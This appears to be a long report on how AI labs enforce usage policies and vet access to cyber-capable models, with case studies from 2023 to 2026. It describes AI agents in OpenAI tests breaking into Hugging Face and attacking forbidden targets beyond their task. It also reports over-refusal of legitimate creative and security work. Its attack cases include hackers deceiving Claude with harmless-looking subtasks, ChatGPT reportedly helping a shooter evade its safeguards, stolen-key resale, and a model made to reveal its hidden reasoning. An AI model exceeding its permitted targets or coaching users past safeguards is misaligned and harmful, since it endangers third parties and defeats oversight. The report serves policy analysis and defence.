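A reasonable compromise would be to offer these agreements mainly to customers whose identity and business the lab has checked. The checks would help make up for the lab seeing less of the traffic. But a trustworthy company can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen API key, and the company would then have to detect the misuse itself.

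### Models sold through cloud companies

Many businesses use a lab's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The cloud company has the contract with the customer and handles the requests, so it is usually better placed than the lab to monitor them. Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring on Azure and decides which customers may have it changed. The lab still writes a usage policy for its model but depends on the cloud company to enforce it or report violations.

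This arrangement works only if the cloud company enforces the model developer's policies, and Klyman's 2024 study found little evidence that cloud companies were doing so. Anthropic says its checks for child sexual abuse material cover its "first-party services", the ones it runs itself, so its 15,079 reports probably leave out material that customers uploaded to Claude through Amazon or Google.

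Because OpenAI and Microsoft monitor their services separately, someone with one account at OpenAI and another on Azure leaves part of the record with each company, and neither part may look suspicious enough to investigate. Companies can solve this by sharing information. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft have jointly disclosed misuse by state-backed groups (OpenAI (2024)). That is practical for a few important investigations, but sharing data on every suspicious customer would create another privacy problem.

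Unauthorised resellers are harder to deal with, because they have no agreement with the lab. Anthropic describes networks that sell access through stolen keys and replace each key when it runs out. Requests from many strangers then look to the lab like those of one legitimate customer. One group also cheated its buyers by advertising cheap access to Claude, secretly sending their requests to a different model, and stealing their Anthropic log-ins to sell to other resellers.

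## Where enforcement failed

Enforcement can break down at any step. A lab may publish a rule and never check whether people follow it. It may notice misuse only after the damage is done, or notice it in time but not tell anyone who could step in. An attacker may hide behind another customer's account. A lab may also choose weak safeguards or block people who have done nothing wrong.

| What went wrong | Case | How the public found out |
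| --- | --- | --- |
| No check behind the rule | ChatGPT wrote targeted political messages, 2023 | A newspaper tested it |
| No check behind the rule | Banned chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, 2024 | Researchers searched the store |
| Detection after the damage | Hackers used Claude, 2025 | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Detection without a warning to police | Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | News reports after the shooting |
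| Hidden identity | Stolen keys to OpenAI's models on Azure, 2024 | Microsoft sued |
| Hidden identity | Thousands of accounts copied OpenAI's models, 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Weak safeguards by choice | Grok's sexualised images of real people, 2025–26 | The images appeared in public posts |
| Harmless use blocked | Complaints about many AI tools | Users posted them on Reddit |

These cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens, because the table leaves out failures that nobody noticed or disclosed. The table may also make careful labs look bad, because a lab that investigates misuse and publishes what it finds will have more known failures than one that doesn't look.

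The application review that OpenAI gave up in 2022 would probably have made some of these failures less likely, but most happened in areas the reviewers never checked.

### Rules with no check behind them

In March 2023, OpenAI banned campaign material aimed at particular groups of voters. That August, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for such messages and got them, as Engadget reported. One request was for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Donald Trump.

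In May, OpenAI had told Semafor that it was working on a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to campaigns or lobbying. The rule covered both volume and targeting, but the planned classifier looked for volume, so even a finished version might have missed the Post's reporters, who asked for one message at a time.

The test showed that nothing would have stopped a campaign worker who ignored the rule, though it did no harm itself and doesn't show that any campaign was using ChatGPT this way. Even after the publicity and OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite of the rule, Mozilla's researchers also got personalised campaign ads from ChatGPT.

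Application review would not have helped here, because the reporters were using OpenAI's own product. It would have worked better against FiscalNote, the Washington company whose plans OpenAI stopped in 2023. One of its products, VoterVoice, helped well-funded interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. The dispute began with how FiscalNote had described its products, and a reviewer would have seen a similar description on the application form.

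#### Banned chatbots in the GPT Store

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 and barred romantic companions from it. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, a study published that year, reported that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots with that label. A single search can't establish what share of the store broke the rules, but it shows that OpenAI was missing violations that were easy to find. The study also warned that banning keywords would only push builders towards synonyms.

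A larger study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), examined how these chatbots handled people's data. The researchers collected 119,274 chatbots and 4,592 Actions, which let a chatbot exchange data with an outside service. They used a language model to sort the data each Action collected and compare it with that Action's privacy policy.

Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected passwords or other sensitive information that OpenAI explicitly prohibits Actions from collecting. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected, but the other 94.2% didn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules on sensitive data. The language model may also have misread some policies.

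A reviewer could have caught both problems, since a chatbot called a girlfriend has a name that shows its purpose, and an Action has to specify the data it requests. But there were too many chatbots to review individually. OpenAI approved its first GPT-3 applications at a rate of about 35 a month, and at that rate, reviewing the chatbots in the study would have taken 284 years. Software could do the simplest checks much faster, leaving people to examine the doubtful cases.

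### Detection after the damage

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

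Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. We can't tell from this how long the hackers had been active before Anthropic noticed them.

The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company, and had divided the job into tasks that looked harmless separately. Account monitoring can catch this kind of deception, but only after enough activity has built up, and an automated attacker can do a lot in that time. Claude's mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained log-in details that didn't work, slowed the hackers down.

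Anthropic said it had improved its classifiers and its methods for detecting such attacks. The Russian group's later theft of identity records showed that these changes had not solved the problem of timing.

Application review would probably not have stopped the hackers. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and had no product to launch. If asked about their purpose, they could have claimed to be a company that tested its clients' defences, which is a real business. A reviewer would have needed to verify the company and its clients, which OpenAI's form did not require.

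### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

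#### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025 for conversations involving gun violence. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to contact the police. They banned her but did not contact the police because, O'Leary later told the Canadian government, they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

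People suing OpenAI give a more damaging account. They claim that two employees who reviewed the shooter's conversations thought she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the authorities (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The two sides therefore disagree about how strong the warning was and why OpenAI decided against passing it on.

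OpenAI says it set a high threshold because unnecessary referrals also do harm. The company told Seek Your Sounds that police turning up at someone's home can be distressing. The concern is reasonable, but OpenAI had options besides doing nothing further and sending armed officers. For instance, it could have asked the police whether they already knew of her and let them decide whether to visit.

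The ban achieved little because she opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to monitor, because the new account lacks the history that made the old one look worrying.

OpenAI had a prearranged meeting with British Columbia officials the day after the shooting. The provincial government says the company did not mention the banned account, and asked the following day for contact details for the RCMP, Canada's federal police. OpenAI says it contacted the police proactively when it heard about the attack.

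#### What OpenAI changed

In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent danger to others, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer, more flexible criteria.

She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The last two matter most, because police contacts are useful only if OpenAI finds the right person and decides to call.

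O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, but OpenAI did not answer. If OpenAI loosened the criteria before February, it could have applied them to people it had already banned, and by its own account this person would have met them.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a check in March. He wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Reviewing a year of flags would take a lot of work, and many would be false. Starting with people whom reviewers had banned for violence would have found the most serious cases faster.

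#### The lawsuits

In a letter to the town that spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government. Thirty were filed in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own lawsuit later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

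OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools, and most of the witnesses and records were there (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful-death rules would leave some families with very little compensation.

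On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases for two further reasons. It argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers chatbot conversations as it covers books and video games.

A man whose wife died at the school had argued that OpenAI had such a duty. He relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and said ChatGPT had played a similar role for the attacker. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

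OpenAI is right about the licence, but that doesn't settle whether a company that has read a threat should have to act on it. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger, and sees far fewer people. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations. Still, they had been asked to judge this exact risk, and according to the plaintiffs, two of them did judge it.

The free-speech argument seems stronger against claims about what ChatGPT wrote than against the claim that staff should have called the police. But if a ruling for the families made labs liable only for threats their staff had read, labs would have a reason to let fewer people read them. A law could avoid this by requiring labs to have a reasonable process for finding and assessing threats, and judging them on that process.

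#### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI and Altman also tried to keep the attacker's conversations secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them on 3 December and ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, withholding material about making weapons and explosives. The magazine Mother Jones had already published some of the conversations. According to its sources, ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the attacker had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

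If those reports are accurate, the decision not to call the police was one of several failures. ChatGPT's training and filters also failed, and she kept using it after the ban.

OpenAI had argued that Canadian privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and an American law on stored communications supported secrecy. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, people's conversations with chatbots may have less legal protection than their emails.

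In a separate case, OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company can have good legal reasons to resist such orders, but outsiders need some of this evidence to learn whether reviewers misjudged an ambiguous account or managers overruled a clear warning, which would call for different remedies.

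Application review would not have identified the attacker, because it examined products and their developers. OpenAI's old rules might have prevented the situation, but only by keeping ChatGPT from everybody, since they did not allow outside developers to launch a chatbot that open-ended. People were already responsible for the step that failed in June 2025, so having people decide instead of software does not rule out this kind of mistake.

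### Attackers who hid who they were

Labs can ban accounts, but they often don't know who is behind them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a probably Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier disruption. The operation was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

#### Stolen keys on Azure

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen API keys to make images with OpenAI's models on Azure. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected customers' log-in details that were exposed online. It got around safety controls and resold the access, along with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities.

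Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of developing the tools. It had also cut off the access it knew about and added safeguards. A lawsuit can expose people whom a ban would only inconvenience, but this one took months, and a Virginia court has limited power over someone in Iran.

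This case is close to a direct test of application review, because Microsoft was still approving each Azure customer at the time. The thieves used the keys of approved customers, so checking those customers more thoroughly would not have stopped them unless it had also led the customers to protect their keys.

#### The copying campaign of July 2026

A group can also use so many accounts that none of them stands out. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a coordinated group had tried to copy the reasoning of its models. OpenAI hides most of the text a model writes while working through a problem, because a competitor could use it to train its own model. The group got the model to reproduce this hidden text in readable form. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

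The activity began at a low level in early July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern, from 4,000 users, on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

Those figures average four prompts per user over the two days. If OpenAI had reviewed only accounts with at least five flagged prompts, as in the earlier example of account monitoring, the average user would have escaped review even with a perfect filter. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* makes the same point with a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks ordinary on its own but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

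OpenAI blamed a core part of the activity on people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, but it published no technical evidence and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Three weeks earlier, American security agencies had accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of copying American models through misused accounts and intermediaries, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That makes OpenAI's accusation more plausible but doesn't prove who ran this campaign.

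OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened sign-up, expanded its monitoring of networks and fixed the flaw. It also warned other labs, because their models had the same weakness. The fix mattered because the operators could have replaced the banned accounts, but OpenAI could do nothing about what they had already copied.

OpenAI gave more detail on the harm in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. It trained two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to a report on the Chinese news site iFeng. This supports both OpenAI's claim that copying can spread dangerous skills and its commercial reasons for keeping the reasoning hidden.

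OpenAI now removes entire networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to iFeng. This is sensible when an operation's accounts don't look suspicious individually. But it also makes mistakes more harmful, because a person who only shares an internet connection or a payment service with the operators could lose an account without doing anything suspicious.

OpenAI's old system would have made this campaign much harder, mostly because of its waitlist. Liam Porr got around the waitlist by borrowing one student's access, but getting 15,000 false applicants past OpenAI's staff would have been difficult. The operators had no product to launch, so they would not have faced application review.

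### Weak safeguards by choice

In the other cases the lab was trying to prevent the misuse, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made looser limits part of its product. In August 2025 it gave its image generator a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly under the original photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

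Anyone could see the images, so detecting them was not the difficulty. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but left the tools available to anyone who paid. Five days later, X said it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. X could presumably have set this limit before launching the feature.

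Regulators acted unusually quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. X made its second change after the first of these actions, so regulatory pressure probably contributed, although public anger and the risk of losing advertisers may have too.

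OpenAI's reviewers would almost certainly have rejected this product if an outside developer had submitted it in 2021, because the danger is obvious from a one-line description. But xAI was both the lab and the developer. A lab's review can restrain its customers, but it doesn't stop the lab from launching a product of its own. In that case, only someone outside the company, such as a regulator, can force a review.

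### Harmless work blocked

Enforcement also fails when it stops people who have done nothing wrong. According to UChicago Computer Science, University of Chicago researchers studied the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. They presented the work at a security conference in August 2025.

Most of the companies explained what they prohibited but spread the rules across terms of service, help pages and FAQs. Few told users exactly how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

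In the Reddit posts, users generally reported that the tools blocked obviously malicious material, but they complained about how the tools treated ordinary creative work. Fiction writers ran into blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists could trigger a filter with an ambiguous word. The same request might pass one time and fail the next, or work on one account and not another. Explanations were generic, and appeals could take a long time.

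Some users avoided the tools altogether. One wrote of being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings". A lab's refusal statistics don't measure this avoidance, because people who give up send no prompts for the filter to block.

People are more likely to post about a bad refusal than about a filter that works, so we can't use the complaints to estimate what share of harmless requests the tools blocked. Some people may also describe their requests as more innocent than they were. The study is better evidence of which mistakes frustrate people, and its findings match what AI Dungeon's players reported in 2021.

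The researchers recommended clearer policies, specific feedback, a bigger role for users in reporting and appeals, and warnings in place of some blocks. Warnings make sense for a violent scene in a novel, where wrongly allowing or blocking the text does little harm, but not for instructions to make a weapon. Their proposal to publish lists of banned terms is riskier, because the lists would help people looking for synonyms to evade the filter as much as they would help honest writers.

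Application review had an advantage here, because a reviewer could allow more violence in a tool for novelists than in a homework helper. A general filter may have only the sentence itself as input. But reviewers also made mistakes, and theirs hurt developers more, because a wrong rejection could keep a whole product and all its harmless uses off the market, rather than blocking one scene for one writer.

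## Vetted access for the most dangerous capabilities

Security testers and criminals may both ask a model for an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw in software to break in. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them. In August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Labs have therefore started checking who is asking and relaxing some filters for customers who pass.

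### From an identity check to trusted access

In 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted certain advanced models. Tying an account to a real person or company makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but it reveals little about what the customer plans to do.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which required customers to verify their identity before using its strongest security capabilities. The program launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, and offered $10 million in API grants, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to accept more defensive work, such as taking apart compiled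 programs, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*.

OpenAI wanted to use objective identity checks to avoid choosing arbitrarily among defenders. Such checks can establish whether a passport is genuine, but OpenAI's later tiers depend on deciding whether someone really does security work, which takes more judgement.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, into two access tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red also covers work that resembles an attack, such as testing a company's defences by trying to get past them.

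Daybreak Blue removed the cybersecurity filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model's training to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, when asked for advanced attack techniques such as getting around a log-in, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests with its filters and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version retrained for Red customers, answered 95%.

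So the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself refused them. Red customers were mainly getting a model that refused fewer requests, since the two models were closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol scored higher for finding and reporting flaws, and did better on a harder exploit test under its standard limits.

#### What an applicant must show

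A company applies for access by filling in a form, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Persona, an identity verification firm, then emails the company's contact to confirm that the business is real. OpenAI makes its own checks and decides which tier the company may use. It may ask about the company's security skills and planned work, and it considers how much the company could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

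Approval takes effect only when the company's administrator turns on access for particular people or projects. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model for a working exploit for a published flaw in the web software React. A model with its normal safeguards may refuse and offer a tool for checking defences instead.

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. OpenAI also requires them to verify their identity and, since September, to log in with a hardware security key. All customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to their own customers.

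Daybreak Blue does less for users of OpenAI's newest models, as OpenAI sets out in its guide to the programme:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Normal safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
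| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI still monitors customers after approving them, and it blocks some requests even in the Red tier. Approval doesn't exempt a customer from data retention. API projects with a zero-retention agreement generally need an additional system called Private Safety Processing.

### GPT-6 Cyber

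On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find software flaws and build exploits for them. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Shao reported that they also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Any of the exploits could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

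OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and at first offered it only to selected customers in the Red tier. It planned to extend access to the whole tier over the following weeks.

The rating alone doesn't explain the restriction, because OpenAI had released Astra broadly in September with the same rating (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two models roughly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI will therefore release a model with dangerous skills to the public if it trusts the model's safeguards, but it vets customers who want those safeguards loosened.

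By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from networks it has approved, so a stolen API key is useless unless the thief can also send requests through the customer's network. In 2024, thieves used stolen keys to reach OpenAI's models on Azure.

Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task. OpenAI later built a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with easy targets the model has no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden target in about 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. That is a large improvement, but a customer who runs the model thousands of times against varied real systems will put it in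 situations the test didn't cover.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic decided against a general release and at first gave the model only to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called the effort Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

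In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). A general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict biology and cybersecurity filters, and described it as about as capable as Mythos Preview. It gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model without those filters. Anthropic now had to decide who could use the model without the filters, rather than who could use it at all.

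#### Three tiers for security work

In October, Anthropic opened the process to more applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Members of Project Glasswing move to its highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing power grids or bank transfer systems |
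| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every applicant must describe their security work. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also asks for evidence that outsiders can check. A testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, though in 2020 it was one of the few things OpenAI asked for to check a developer's background.

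Applicants must also attest to their own security. In the Red Team tier this includes background checks, company-controlled devices and frequent replacement of API keys. Some of these conditions would be excessive for an ordinary customer, but an attacker who took over one of these accounts would also get its looser filters.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do in the Red Team tier.

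Anthropic forbids even approved customers from uses such as extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps their data and has people review what its software flags, though some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

#### Products built on vetted access

Approval covers only a customer's own security work. A firm that wants to serve others needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff use Claude and deliver the finished work. In the Defense tier, it also accepts products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

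This is application review again, with much the same test for open-endedness that OpenAI used for GPT-3. As with GPT-3, the concern is that an open-ended product would give the capability to people the lab had never checked.

#### Biology

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users whose work the filters obstruct. Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology filters. Anthropic announced a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with Mythos 5.1, according to Liu in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

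Keeping the two separate makes sense, because a penetration tester doesn't need help with biological viruses. Vetting biologists also seems harder. A tester can show that the system's owner has agreed to the test, but nobody can give equivalent consent for research on a dangerous pathogen. A university post shows that a person does real research, but the rare researcher with bad intentions may have one too.

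### The government restrictions of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order under which labs could voluntarily let federal agencies examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The trusted organisations using Mythos 5 also lost access.

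Labs had been basing access on customers' identity and purpose, but the order based it on nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. For a public model, such checks would mean collecting citizenship details from millions of people, most of whom want help with emails or code.

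On 26 June, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, it withdrew the restrictions on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for them, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

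The US government lifted export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly to prevent access by foreign nationals.

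#### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only a small group of government-approved partners could use the model for the time being. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The company expected wider availability within weeks, and released the model in July.

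The executive order made participation voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because the government had just taken a competitor's models away from all customers. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", so by its own measure the model was less dangerous than Astra, which had reached that level when OpenAI broadly released it in September.

#### Were the restrictions justified?

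The order against Anthropic reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, and O'Brien said a broad group of security experts was critical of it.

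Anthropic acknowledged that jailbreaks were possible but said Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than any that developers had previously deployed. The Center for AI Safety presented the opposing argument in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. It noted that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily bypass them, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would lead a government to act against other technologies.

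That argument is sound, but it depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. A jailbreak that only gets help with a few tasks other models already perform adds little danger, while one that removes the filters gives the public something close to Mythos 5. Stamos had read an analysis of the evidence and thought it showed the less serious kind. Whichever view is right, the government also did harm by taking Mythos 5 away from approved defenders for two weeks. It could have let them keep their access while it examined the jailbreak in the public model.

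### Anthropic pauses general releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the pause will last until the company can improve them and has already delayed some launches.

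Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with a six-week delay to work on new protections. He wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that it knew a skilled attacker might break. It is now more cautious and holds a model back if the filters aren't good enough for what that model can do. But the decision is Anthropic's alone, and a competitor with weaker filters can still release a similar model. The pause applies to general release, so it doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from giving new models to vetted customers first, as it did with Mythos Preview.

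### How vetting compares with the review of 2020

The new programmes and OpenAI's old application review both delay access until someone has checked the applicant, but they differ in most other ways.

| | OpenAI's review from 2020 | Vetted access in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the lab reviews | The product, its users and its safeguards | The customer's identity, security work and account protection |
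| Who needs approval | Every developer with a live application | Customers who want looser safeguards or a restricted model |
| Numbers admitted | More than 300 applications in nine months | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams at OpenAI by spring; about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing by June |
| Who decides | OpenAI's staff | The lab, with the US government involved in Anthropic's highest tier |
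| What the lab watches afterwards | Token use, and whether an application still sends the approved prompt | Requests and stored conversations, with limits on users or networks |

The table counts applicants who got in, so it can't show which system was stricter.

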